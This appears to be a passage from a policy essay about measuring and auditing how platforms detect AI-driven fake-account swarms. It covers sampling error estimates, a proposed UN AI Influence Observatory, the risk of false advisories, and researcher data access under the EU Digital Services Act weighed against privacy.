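The platform also needs to learn what its checks miss, and random samples of cleared accounts are much better at showing this for the login check than for the detector. In the example, the login check clears 10,070 accounts, of which 180 are targets, so a careful review of 500 chosen at random should find about nine. The detector clears about 989,000 accounts, of which only 100 are targets, so a random sample of 500 would have a 5% chance of including any. The platform should use random samples alongside targeted searches, but finding no targets in a small sample reveals little about how many the detector misses.

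Permitted test accounts, planted among consenting users, can fill part of that gap. If the screen caught 90 out of 100 test accounts, its detection rate for similar accounts would probably be between 83% and 94%. The tests should include small networks, old accounts and current language models.

Schroeder and colleagues also suggest testing detectors against simulated swarms before each election, which could reveal a weakness before an operator exploits it.

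The platform should publish the lead sources, start dates and shared network identifiers needed for a capture-recapture estimate. It should also publish how many accounts it flagged, reviewed, cleared and removed, so outsiders can see where cases drop out and calculate precision. The number of accounts restored after an appeal would reveal some of the wrongful removals.

Appeals would reveal only some mistakes, since many people may not bother to appeal or understand why they lost their account. The platform should also have separate reviewers check a random sample of removals. Meta has said that its Oversight Board, which reviews its moderation decisions, will for the first time examine the company's approach to disabling accounts.

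### The proposed AI Influence Observatory

No single company can produce all these records, because operators use several platforms and AI models. Schroeder and colleagues propose a UN-backed AI Influence Observatory to combine the evidence. Platforms and AI companies would send it anonymised signs of coordination, and civil society groups would contribute reports from the public. The observatory would quickly publish advisories ranking incidents by how confident it was about their origin and how much harm they might do. It would also keep a public, searchable database of verified operations for researchers, journalists and election authorities.

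An observatory could match networks across companies and apply one definition to all of them, which the companies' separate reports don't do. But it would need identifiers to recognise the same network in two datasets, and those could make the data less anonymous. It would also have to record who found each network first, because sharing leads makes the companies' lists less independent.

The proposed governing board would include rotating delegates from UN member states, independent technologists, data engineers and civil society watchdogs. This would give the observatory international legitimacy, but some governments run covert networks and would have an interest in delaying or weakening findings about their own. Barring delegates from cases involving their countries would reduce the problem, though a delegate could still protect an ally.

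Speed makes mistakes more likely too. A false advisory a few days before an election could discredit a genuine movement, and a later correction might reach few voters. Schroeder and colleagues expect people to discredit genuine users by accusing them of being bots. The same risk applies to their proposed "AI shields", software on users' own devices that would label posts highly likely to have come from a swarm. With the example detector's 8% precision, a shield would label about 11 innocent accounts for every fake one.

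The observatory would be most useful if it took time to verify cases before publishing them and labelled early warnings as uncertain. Its database would still contain only detected operations, so its totals could not serve as a base rate either.

### Researcher access and privacy

Existing EU rules could help outsiders check platforms' work. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks their services pose, including risks to elections. They must also undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). Since October 29, 2025, vetted researchers have been able to request platforms' internal data (Agence Europe, *DSA*, 2025).

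Progress has been slow. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reported that national regulators had received 49 applications by May 19. Four months later, they had approved none of the applications for internal data, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a summary of a talk by the social scientist Katrin Weller.

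Applicants need a data protection plan and must show that they can't get the data from public sources. They have to apply separately for each platform, which makes it especially hard to study networks that operate on several. Weller also described the platforms' catalogues of available data as superficial, so researchers may have to guess what to ask for.

The law doesn't define "data", which gives companies another way to limit access. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms take the word to mean only anonymised, aggregated numbers in predefined datasets. Researchers could use such numbers to calculate how many alarms a platform confirmed, but not to check whether its investigators were right.

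The rules will soon cover an AI service as well. *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* (Schumacher, 2026) reports that the European Commission added ChatGPT and Reddit to its list of very large services on August 31, 2026. CADE's *EU classifies ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox as very large online services* says their new duties take effect by January 2027. Researchers could then try to compare the networks that OpenAI and the platforms have found. But the Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine, and it is unclear whether researchers could obtain evidence about users OpenAI has banned for running fake accounts.

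Privacy is a serious objection to broad data access, because almost everyone in a random sample of accounts is innocent. Reviewers may need to see these people's logins, contacts and private account histories to distinguish them from well-disguised fakes. If a list of flagged accounts leaked, people whom the detector had wrongly flagged could face accusations even after the platform had cleared them. In some countries, the list could also help the authorities identify dissidents.

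The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) advise platforms that collecting as little personal data as possible can help reduce the risks the DSA covers. A platform that identifies such a risk will probably also have to carry out a formal data protection assessment.

Independent checks can meet these requirements if researchers work on the platform's own secure systems. A small vetted team could examine the full evidence for a random sample of flagged, cleared and removed accounts, without copying it or learning users' names. It would publish only error rates, broken down by language and political community where groups were large enough to protect individuals. A single average would hide differences between political groups as large as those in Antonakaki and Ioannidis's Telegram test.
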